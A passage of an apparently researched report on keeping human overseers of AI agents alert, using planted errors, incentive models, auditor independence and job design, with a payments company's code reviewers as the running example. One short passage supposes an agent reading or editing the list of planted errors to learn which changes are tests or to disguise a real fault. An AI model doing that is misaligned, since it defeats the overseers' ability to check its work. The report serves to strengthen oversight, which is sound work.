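The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which Britain has kept in its own law, prohibits any indication that a threat is false until the airport screener has had the chance to respond. A message then appears with the image, whether the screener caught the false threat or missed it. If the screener raised an alarm when the computer had inserted no false threat, a message appears for that too, and the alarm could be real. Airports can adjust how often false threats appear. They must keep each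 screener's results for at least 12 months, and a screener should not see the same prerecorded bag twice in that time.

In one field study, 4% of images contained a false threat, a far higher rate than that of real guns and bombs (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners typically catch 80–90% of false threats. At many airports, European rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

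It is harder to establish whether false threats make screeners better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the American government keeps its performance data secret.

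Collecting scores also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because their software was incompatible with it. Officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyze test results for national trends that could improve training.

### What planted targets do in the laboratory

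Becker and colleagues ran four experiments in which students searched for a letter among similar shapes. In the first, 102 students looked for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Each student searched 250 displays without planted targets and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. For 50 students, the extras were scattered among the real displays and all contained a T, which the computer circled after the student answered. The other 52 got their extras in one batch halfway through, and half of that batch contained a T. Both arrangements improved detection of the real targets by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

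In the second experiment, 160 students searched for two letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other one. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. They tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter that was planted more often but did not examine more shapes overall, which may explain the earlier result.

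The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit came from feedback. For 38 of the 81 students, nothing distinguished the planted targets from real ones, and they still improved. Across both groups, detection of the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making a particular target seem more common.

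They still recommend feedback, because students who received it found 75.1% of real targets and the others found 68.0%. This is weak support, because the gap was not significantly smaller when there were no planted targets and nobody got feedback. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of students.

Breast screening is a less encouraging comparison. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader could do better than two if the time saved went into reading extra images known to contain a target. Their participants, who were not radiologists, searched for letters in one experiment and for blurred disks resembling tumors in another. The extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%, and participants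 knew why these images had been added.

In the experiment with disks, people using the extra images caught more targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was about the same as under double reading. The experiment with letters had a similar but less clear result. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 people doing the initial searching, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

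This study compared planted targets with a second reader. It did not test a lone reader without planted targets, so it does not show that they do nothing. For the payments company, it suggests that a second independent review might be as good a use of an overseer's time as planted errors, if the only aim is to catch more faults. But a second review would not show what share of faults both people missed.

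Most earlier remedies for missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of frequent targets helped in 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. In later studies, bursts also improved the sensitivity of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cancer. The effect seems to wear off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread planted errors through the work. Chen and Howe describe another exception from the 2007 experiments. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, although a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

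An organizer can also make rare targets seem more important. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, ran four online experiments with 36 people each. People who earned more points for rare targets than for common ones missed fewer rare targets than people in a separate experiment who earned the same for all targets. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did, and earlier studies of reward had conflicting results.

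People's threshold for reporting a fault rises when faults are rare, and planted errors can probably lower it. Lowering it may be worthwhile even if sensitivity stays the same. For the overseer whose raised threshold had cut detection from 90% to 61%, a return to the old threshold would bring detection back to 90%, but false flags would rise from about 2 to 20 in every 400 sound changes.

### Choosing and making the errors

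The payments company should first choose the kinds of fault it most needs people to catch, such as a missing duplicate-payment check or a refund sent to the wrong account. It then needs to plant varied examples of every important kind, because students improved only on the targets that experimenters planted.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Human overseers may miss different kinds of errors, but the missing payment check is also an omission, and a company that planted only incorrect lines of code would never test whether its overseers notice omissions.

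An engineer could plant an error by altering one part of a real change, leaving the surrounding code and the agent's notes in their usual style. A second engineer would then confirm that the fault was real and serious. This check could follow *Tampered ML* (2026), in which reviewers saw an original experiment design beside one with an inserted flaw and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. The company should discard any change if experienced engineers dispute its supposed fault.

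A real fault can still look planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images containing false threats. The set included extra images that screeners had missed at work. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the screeners considered 34% of images unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects or lay at odd angles. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Only 8% of images looked unrealistic when the threat was inside a bag, compared with 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

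The equivalent in code might be a fault the agent would never make, or a planted change that always arrives at nine in the morning. The company could mix planted faults with real ones from its records and ask engineers who have seen neither to identify the planted ones. If the engineers do much better than guessing, overseers could too. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more threats in cluttered bags but still some in simple trays, so that screeners keep checking the trays. The company should also plant some faults in short, simple changes. It should add real faults to its library as people discover them.

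### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer handles 200 items a day and one in 1,000 contains a real error. The reviewer sees about one real error in a five-day week, so seeing 100 would take about two years. If 2% of the items are planted errors, the reviewer gets four tests a day, or 100 in 25 working days.

If the reviewer catches 80 of those 100, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078

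If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors like these is probably within 8 percentage points of 80%. This is precise enough to notice a serious problem, but a 10-point difference between two reviewers with 100 tests each could easily be chance. Splitting the 100 tests equally among five kinds of error would widen the margin to about 18 points for each kind.

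The payments company's overseers read far fewer items. Each overseer works 28 review shifts a year and reads twenty changes a shift, for a total of 560 changes. The table shows how precisely the company could measure an 80% detection rate if some of those changes were planted, and how long overseers would spend reading the planted changes at 24 minutes each.

| Share of changes that are planted | Planted errors per overseer a year | Margin for one overseer | Margin for all six combined | Reading time per overseer a year |
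|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | About 24 points | About 10 points | 4.5 hours |
| 5% | 28 | About 15 points | About 6 points | 11 hours |
| 10% | 56 | About 10 points | About 4 points | 22 hours |

At 2%, the company would learn something about the team but very little about any one person. A rate of 5% seems a reasonable start, and the yearly unaided test would provide more evidence about individuals. But if every overseer got different planted errors, somebody would have to make 168 a year. If each took two hours to make, which is a guess, that would be 336 hours, almost as much time as one overseer spends on practice in a year. The company could give the same error to several overseers if they did not discuss it.

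These rates may be high enough to measure detection but too low to improve attention. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the scattered extra targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting faults at a rate of 5% would make them about fifty times as common as one in 1,000, but still only about half as common as the targets were before the experiment added extras. Nobody has established the lowest rate that keeps people alert when they review code.

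### Containing the errors and responding to misses

A planted fault that reaches customers can do the same harm as any other fault, so the company should keep planted changes in a separate copy of the code and set the release system to block them even if an overseer approves them. The company should test this block with a harmless change before relying on it. It must also keep planted code out of the agent's training data and any code the agent will build on.

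The list of planted errors needs protection too. If the agent could read the list, it could learn which changes are used as tests, and if it could edit the list, it could pass off a real fault as a planted one. European rules allow only authorized people to manage the airport system. At the payments company, two people outside the review team could control the list, and both would have to approve any edit.

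Overseers should get feedback as soon as they have recorded a decision. If they miss a planted error, they should see the error and the evidence that would have exposed it. If they flag a change that was not planted, they should learn at once that it is not a test. Airport screeners get such a message, so they don't have to guess whether an alarm is a drill. This feedback also avoids the drawbacks of confirming every correct approval.

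A single miss should lead to an explanation, perhaps with some practice on that kind of fault, but penalties or suspension need more evidence. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of planted errors on average, gets 20 a month and must retrain after any month with fewer than 14 catches. The chance of failing through bad luck is about 9% in any given month and about two in three at least once in a year. With 100 planted errors and the same 70% pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck is below 1%.

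The company should also track false flags, but before counting a flag as false, somebody must check that the change really was sound.

### How the tests can mislead

Overseers may learn to recognize the tests instead of the errors. Their scores would then rise while their ability to catch real errors stayed the same or fell. Even without obvious clues, a planted error may be easier to find than a real one, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think airport screeners' scores on planted threats probably overstate how many real threats they catch. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted threats also tend to do better on a separate certification test.

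People may also search mainly for the kinds of error that the company plants. Students did not become significantly worse at finding the letter that experimenters never planted, but their attention shifted toward the common one. To check for this, the company could plant one kind of error only in the yearly test. If overseers' scores fell on that kind but improved on all the others, the planted errors would be narrowing their search.

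Even perfectly realistic planted errors still produce false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 items contains a real error and 2% contain planted ones, about 20 of every 21 errors a reviewer encounters are planted. Someone who finds a dangerous change may reasonably assume it is a test and delay calling for help. The immediate message should prevent much of this if the system is working. If the system is down, overseers should treat every error as real.

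It is harder to predict whether overseers will resent the tests. An overseer who discovers secret tests may feel that the company set a trap. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. A company could likewise tell overseers that it plants errors, how often, who sees the scores and what follows from a low one, without revealing which changes are tests. The company would lose little by telling them, because planted targets helped people in these experiments even when they knew about them.

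### Whether planted errors make the work more engaging

Becker and colleagues write that airport screeners have reported that false threats make their work more engaging. This is plausible because almost every bag is harmless and screeners otherwise get little evidence that they are good at the job. At a 5% planting rate, a payments overseer who catches 80% of planted errors would find about 22 a year. Without planted errors, an overseer might find one real fault every year or two.

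The feedback could matter more if nobody needed to earn a living, because planted errors would let volunteers see their progress. But the screeners were paid, so they already had a reason to turn up. Volunteers might enjoy the challenge for a few months and then tire of finding errors that colleagues had planted. Finding a planted error also doesn't protect any customers, so the company should also report what the team's real discoveries prevented.

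An organizer could test whether planted errors affect whether volunteers keep reviewing by randomly giving some new volunteers planted errors with feedback and others the same amount of ordinary review, then recording who is still reviewing a year later. Asking volunteers whether they liked the planted errors would be less informative, since people who disliked them may already have left.

### From X-rays to an AI's code and reasoning

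Most of the evidence that planted errors improve attention comes from searches for something visible, such as a crossbar for students or the outline of a gun for screeners. To notice a missing payment check, an overseer has to understand what the code should do. Students also took about three seconds to declare a display empty, whereas the payments overseers have 24 minutes per change.

Planting several kinds of missing check might lead overseers to ask more often what a change has removed. Wolfe's experiment with tools suggests that a common target can help people find a rare one in the same category, even if the two differ. But nobody knows whether overseers would treat a missing payment check and a missing refund limit as the same category. An experiment could plant one of them in overseers' daily work and later test them on the other.

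The evidence for using planted errors to measure oversight carries over more easily. Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands and the coding experiment with hidden defects both used known faults to find what people missed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 paper on weaknesses in AI safety, recommends that organizations test reviewers' power to exercise independent judgment instead of merely claiming that a human is involved. In the paper, that power includes time, evidence and authority as well as expertise. Planted errors can reveal that people miss faults, but the company would have to investigate why.

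*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents that help develop new AI. It cites airports as a precedent, along with American clinical laboratories, which must analyze samples whose results the test organizers already know. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has used planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But they say nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They also expect any such test to overstate how often reviewers catch real failures, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

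Planted flaws test different parts of the system depending on where they enter it. If a company plants 100 flaws in its agents' work, the monitor flags 90 for review, and reviewers recognize 80% of those, 72 are caught. The reviewers never saw 10 of the 28 that were missed, so a low overall score could lead the company to retrain the wrong part of the system. Planting some flaws directly among the cases that reach reviewers would measure the reviewers' performance separately.

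Planted errors are also harder to use for testing oversight of an AI's reasoning, because experts may disagree about whether a research plan is flawed. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers deliberately flawed proposals for major steps, such as a large training run, and measuring how many they override. If a company makes only ten such decisions a year, faking one proposal in ten would test its decision-makers only once a year. The company would do better to test them on a set of simulated decisions.

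Ordinary transcript review is more frequent but can still provide too few tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 agent transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If 2% of those 50 contained a planted flaw, the whole review team would get one test a week and need almost two years to reach 100 tests. If 10% did, it would need 20 weeks.

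## Paying for careful checking, and auditing the checkers

An organization that counts the planted errors each overseer catches can also pay for each catch. Paying overseers whenever the work they approve turns out to be right gets more expensive as the AI improves, though it seems simpler. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox.

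### Why rewards for correct results become so expensive

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output. The AI gets a share p of items wrong. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and, in the simplest version, catches a share e of the AI's errors. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each increase in effort costs more than the last. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a reward R for each item that ends up correct.

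An item ends up wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it, which has a probability of p × (1 − e). The worker's expected gain per item is therefore

R × [1 − p × (1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at a rate of Rp and the cost at a rate of e. The worker does best where the two rates are equal, at e = Rp. If the employer wants half the errors caught, R must be 50 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

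Almost all of this money is wasted. With a reward of 50, a worker who approves everything unread collects an average of 49.50 per item, because the AI is right 99 times in 100. A worker who catches half of the errors earns only 0.25 more per item.

Suppose an overseer at the payments company would want $20 to check a change as thoroughly as possible instead of approving it without checking. In the model, that $20 corresponds to half a unit, so a unit is worth $40. The company would have to pay $2,000 for every correct change, or about $1.1 million a year to an overseer who reads 560 changes. If the agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the company would have to pay about $11 million a year.

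Yin and colleagues prove that any pay that depends only on whether the finished items are correct must grow without limit as p falls. This holds even when pay is based on a random sample of items or on whether two workers agree. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p. For more complicated rules, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

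The general proof starts from the fact that extra effort barely changes accuracy when the AI is nearly always right. To make effort worthwhile, pay must therefore rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. The slope must be at least a constant divided by the remaining error rate. Adding up these slopes on the way to perfect accuracy gives the total rise in pay, which has no upper limit.

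According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, companies may respond by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors.

### Bounties and error-free batches

Yin and colleagues' proof leaves an employer at least two ways to pay for real results, though neither looks practical for the payments company. The calculations here use their model but are not in their paper.

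The employer could pay a bounty for each real error a worker catches, and nothing when the AI was right. The bounty would still have to be 50 when p is 1% and 500 when p is 0.1%, but it would cost only 0.25 per item on average because the employer would rarely pay it. At the payments company, with one faulty change in 1,000, the bounty would be $20,000, and an overseer who caught half of the faults would earn one about every three and a half years. Such a rare payment probably wouldn't keep anyone careful from day to day, and anyone able to slip a fault into the code would have a strong reason to do so.

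The employer could also pay only for batches with no missed errors, and make the batches larger as the AI improves. The proof assumes a fixed number of items, so it doesn't rule this out. If 1% of items contain errors and each batch has 100 items, a bonus of about 82 per batch with no missed errors would lead the worker to catch half of the errors, at an average cost of about 0.50 per item. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, a batch would need 1,000 changes, which would take one payments overseer nearly two years to read. Somebody would then have to establish that the overseer had missed no errors in any of the 1,000.

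### A bonus for each planted error

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to make a share r of the items planted errors and pay a bonus b for each one the worker catches. The expected gain per item from effort is then

r × b × e − e²/2

The worker's best choice is e = rb, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If 5% of items are planted errors and the bonus is 10, the worker catches half of the planted errors, and the employer pays an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item. Because the worker can't tell planted errors from real ones, they also catch half of the real ones.

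For the payments company, this means a bonus of $400 for each planted error caught. An overseer would get 28 planted errors a year, catch 14 and earn $5,600. To get 90% caught, the company would have to pay $720 per catch, or about $18,000 a year per overseer. Making the errors would also add about six minutes of work for every change reviewed, if each error takes two hours to make, as guessed earlier. The company could plant half as many errors and double the bonus without changing e, but a bonus that comes up less often starts to resemble the bounty.

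The result depends on several assumptions:

- Overseers know the share of planted errors, the size of the bonus and how much their effort helps, and they choose whatever leaves them best off.
- They cannot tell which items are planted. If they can guess, they will save their effort for the suspicious ones.
- Overseers are alike, and effort catches errors at a known rate. An overseer who has lost the skill could try hard and catch nothing.
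- Overseers care only about money and effort.
- The employer cannot fine them, because pay never falls below zero.
- Nobody can earn a bonus by flagging everything.

The last assumption is reasonable in Yin and colleagues' main example, in which workers label data and must supply the right answer. But a payments overseer who only had to press a button could collect every bonus without reading any code. The company could pay the bonus only when the overseer identifies the fault, or it could deduct about $21 for each sound change flagged, enough to cancel the gain from flagging everything.

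Yin and colleagues tried their method on survey and protein data and found that it reached the same precision as rival methods for 70–80% less money. But they assumed the workers would respond to pay as the model predicts. Whether real overseers would do so remains untested.

### When overseers don't need the money

The model can be extended to people with secure incomes, although Yin and colleagues do not do this. Let m stand for how much money matters to an overseer, with m = 1 for the worker in the original model. Effort becomes e = r × m × b. If money matters a tenth as much, the bonus must be ten times larger to have the same effect. To get half of the planted errors caught, the payments company would have to offer $4,000 for each one caught, or $56,000 a year per overseer. The tenth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured m in a society where people don't need to earn.

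Such an overseer would need other reasons to be careful. Suppose catching a real error gives them satisfaction worth s, and checking well gives them satisfaction worth v × e whether or not they find anything. If these simply add to the bonus, the overseer chooses

e = r × m × b + p × s + v

| What the overseer gets | Share of errors caught when p is 1% | Share caught when p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
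| Reward of 50 per correct item | 50% | 5% |
| Bonus of 10 per planted error caught (5% planted) | 50% | 50% |
| The same bonus, when money matters a tenth as much | 5% | 5% |
| Satisfaction worth 10 per real error caught | 10% | 1% |
| Satisfaction worth 0.3 × e from checking well | 30% | 30% |

The pleasure of catching real errors fades as the AI improves, for the same reason that ordinary rewards do, but the satisfaction of checking well does not. An organizer recruiting people with secure incomes should therefore prefer someone who takes pride in a thorough review over someone who hopes to expose a rogue AI. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but Yin and colleagues' model leaves out norms, so it can't settle the question.

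A bonus could also damage this pride, since payment sometimes crowds out other motives. For an overseer with v = 0.5 to whom money matters a tenth as much, a bonus of 10 adds only 0.05 to effort. If the offer makes checking feel like piecework and lowers v below 0.45, they will check less carefully than they did without the bonus.

### When AI makes careless work easier

AI makes errors rarer, but it also makes it easier to produce work that looks acceptable. Fahn, Li and Sun show in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026) how this can raise the cost of motivating people. In their model, careful work always gives a good result and careless work sometimes does. The employer sees only the result and cannot pay a negative wage. AI makes both kinds of work easier, especially careless work.

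Suppose careful work takes $6 worth of a worker's effort and always succeeds, while careless work takes $4 worth and succeeds 80% of the time. The employer pays a wage only for a good result. Carelessness saves the worker $2 of effort but gives up a fifth of the expected wage, so the wage must be at least $10 to make care worthwhile. If AI cuts the effort to $5 and $1, carelessness saves $4 and the wage must be at least $20, so the employer has to pay twice as much for careful work even though the job has become easier.

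The employer may then stop asking for care. In an example where a good result is worth 30 and the worker could get 2 elsewhere, the employer originally earns 20 from careful work and 18 from careless work. With AI, it earns 10 from careful work and 21 from careless work, so it switches to careless work. The worker's gain then falls from 4 to 2, and the combined gain of employer and worker falls from 24 to 23.

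Overseeing an AI agent seems to fit this description, because approving a well-explained change takes seconds, while reading it properly still takes 24 minutes. But Fahn and colleagues based their assumption about effort on studies of work such as writing and customer support, so nobody has confirmed it for oversight.

They also find that careful jobs survive more easily when workers have better alternatives. If the worker in the example could get 15 elsewhere, the employer would have to pay well even for careless work, and careful work would again be more profitable. A generous unemployment benefit could have this effect because people lose it when they take a job, but an unconditional income would not, because they would keep it. An unconditional income would also make money matter less to workers. If money mattered a tenth as much, the wage needed for careful work would be 200 instead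 of 20.

### Auditors who work for the companies they audit

Auditing shows what can go wrong when people are paid to doubt what others tell them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which about half of 473 plants were randomly assigned to a new arrangement.

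| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

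Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found 59% of plants above it. Many auditors had probably not taken the readings at all, since plants often paid them less than the measurements would have cost. An overseer who approves a change without opening it is similarly vouching for something they haven't checked.

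The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, where they were assigned at random and faced re-checks, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual arrangement. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

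The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because re-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and higher pay alone would not stop side payments. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy payments began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

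The payments company could adopt most of this. A regulator could assign an outside auditor to review a sample of the overseers' decisions, pay the auditor from a levy on all such companies, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the reviews. Two auditors may miss the same fault in code, so the regulator should also plant errors in the sample.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly dishonest, whereas many overseers of AI miss faults despite good intentions. The auditors also needed their fees. If nobody needed to earn money, auditors would have less reason to please their clients, but paying them for accuracy would also have less effect. Assigning auditors at random would still stop companies from choosing a friend or someone who admires their product.

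### Why changing auditors regularly may not be enough

False reports were common in Gujarat even though it made companies change auditors every few years, a rule often proposed to keep auditors and companies from becoming too close. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues' account of the market suggests why. An auditor with a reputation for leniency can expect another plant to hire them when their three years at one plant end. Rotation ends that relationship, but plants still choose their next auditor. The limit may still have done some good. The experiment can't rule that out, because it did not include plants without the limit.

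In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, supported compulsory rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation also has a drawback for AI oversight, because a new auditor has to learn the code. A regulator that wanted rotation could choose each successor itself and have the old and new auditors review the same changes for a month.

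### Inspecting the inspectors

The 2002 reform created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Auditors are trained professionals who know that an inspector may read their files. Even so, across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found this problem in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and expected 39% for 2024.

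At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with faults rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). In 2025 it was 8%. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that two somewhat smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

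These figures don't measure how often auditors miss errors. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and that they read only parts of each one. A fault in the audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The mix of audits also changes, so the PCAOB warns against comparing years or firms.

The drop to 8% could mean that audits improved or that inspections became more lenient. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is skeptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the four firms' improvement was random, and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14–17%. The SEC had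 cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings before publication, but admits this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that internationally, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

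Giving inspectors a few audit files with planted errors each year could have helped settle the question. A steady detection rate would have suggested that the audits themselves had improved. Tracing those files to the final reports would have shown whether anyone had removed the findings.

Checkers can be audited, and their auditors audited in turn, without much extra work. If a second team repeats 20% of the reviews, a third repeats 20% of the second team's, and so on without end, all the added layers together require only 25% as much work as the original reviews. But they add little protection if the same person can overrule all of them.

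### Liability for missed errors

A company or a court could fine overseers for the errors they miss instead of paying them for the ones they catch. In Yin and colleagues' model, a fine of F for each missed error would give e = Fp, so the fine would have to grow as the AI improved. If one change in 1,000 were faulty, it would take a fine of $20,000 per missed fault to get a payments overseer to catch half of the faults. If only one missed fault in four were ever discovered, the fine would have to be $80,000. On average the overseer would lose about $5,600 a year, which the company could add to their salary, but few people would want a job that could cost them $80,000 in one afternoon, and volunteers would have even less reason to accept it.

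Heavy fines also encourage defensive flagging, in which overseers block sound work to protect themselves. Suppose a false flag costs an overseer $10 worth of trouble and a missed fault costs $20,000. The overseer then gains by flagging any change with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being faulty. The average change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, so the overseer would do better to flag it than to approve it unread. Penalties for false flags would reduce this, but an overseer who faced penalties for both mistakes might resign.

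Liability can also fall on someone who had no control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue it. A payments overseer sees the change only after the agent has made most of those decisions. If the company then allows five minutes for review, fining the overseer for a double charge would punish them for the company's schedule, and the company would have little reason to change that schedule.

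Making the company liable for the harm would be fairer, because it decides how much time, training and authority overseers get. Overseers would answer only for what they control, such as approving a change they never opened or hiding a conflict of interest. A liable company has a reason to pay for practice and for tests with planted errors, although Gan and Gan's model shows that it may still let its reserve of skill shrink unless someone sets a minimum.

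Liability also depends on someone enforcing it. The PCAOB's chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors that year before she left and five afterwards. The earlier cases accounted for more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. An auditor's risk of punishment can evidently change within months without any change in the law.

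### Reputation and who it serves

A good reputation could motivate overseers who don't need a bonus or a career. Prizes had a modest effect of this kind on Wikipedia editors. But the effect depends on whose opinion matters. Gujarat's auditors gained from a reputation for leniency when the plants they audited hired them. Once a regulator assigned them and re-checked their work, they had more to gain from a reputation for accuracy.

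At the payments company, a manager under pressure to release changes may value an overseer who rarely objects. A regulator or a customers' group would have more use for one who finds faults, so they should have a say in appointing overseers and see the results of the planted-error tests. The company should publish only the team's combined score until each person has taken enough tests for individual scores to be compared reliably.

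## Giving overseers authority and work worth doing

Pay, prizes and reputation are external rewards, and an overseer who has them still spends the day reading code that is nearly always sound. Whether overseers check as carefully in their fifth year as in their first also depends on what the job involves and what they have the power to change.

### How monitoring rates as a job

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham identified five job characteristics that they expected to make people care about doing their work well. The table gives illustrative ratings of these characteristics, from 1 to 7, for a payments overseer who only approves or blocks the agent's changes.

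| Characteristic | What it means | Pure monitoring | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | The job uses several skills | The overseer reads code changes all day | 2 |
| Whole task | The person sees a piece of work through from start to finish | The agent does everything except the approval | 2 |
| Significance | The work affects other people | A missed fault could charge thousands of customers twice | 6 |
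| Autonomy | The person decides how and when to work | The agent determines what arrives and when | 2 |
| Feedback | The work itself shows how well the person is doing | A good approval and a missed fault can look the same for months | 1 |

In Hackman and Oldham's theory, the first three characteristics make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback tells them how it turned out. They thought people needed all of this at once, so they multiplied:

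motivating potential = (variety + whole task + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Pure monitoring scores 6.7 out of a possible 343, despite its high significance. Raising feedback from 1 to 4 would increase the score to 26.7, but raising variety by three points would increase it only to 8.7. If the formula is right, a company should show overseers their results before giving them more varied work.

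The research supports the five characteristics better than it supports the formula. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris pooled nearly 200 studies in 1987 and found that adding the ratings predicted people's reactions to their jobs at least as well as multiplying them. If the ratings are added, three extra points of variety would help as much as three extra points of feedback.

In 2007, Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson combined 259 studies of about 220,000 people. People whose jobs had more of these characteristics were more satisfied, but the link with performance was much weaker. Autonomy had a correlation of only 0.17 with objective measures of performance. Redesigning the job might therefore make overseers happier without helping them catch more faults. The characteristics of the work itself explained only 2% of the differences in whether people intended to leave,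 while social features such as support from colleagues explained a further 24%. An organizer who wants volunteers to stay should probably worry about isolation at least as much as dull work.

Many of these studies asked workers to rate their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, which tends to inflate correlations. Nearly all the workers also needed their wages. People who don't need wages might be quicker to leave a dull job, so job design could matter more for them.

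### What people wanted after overseeing an AI

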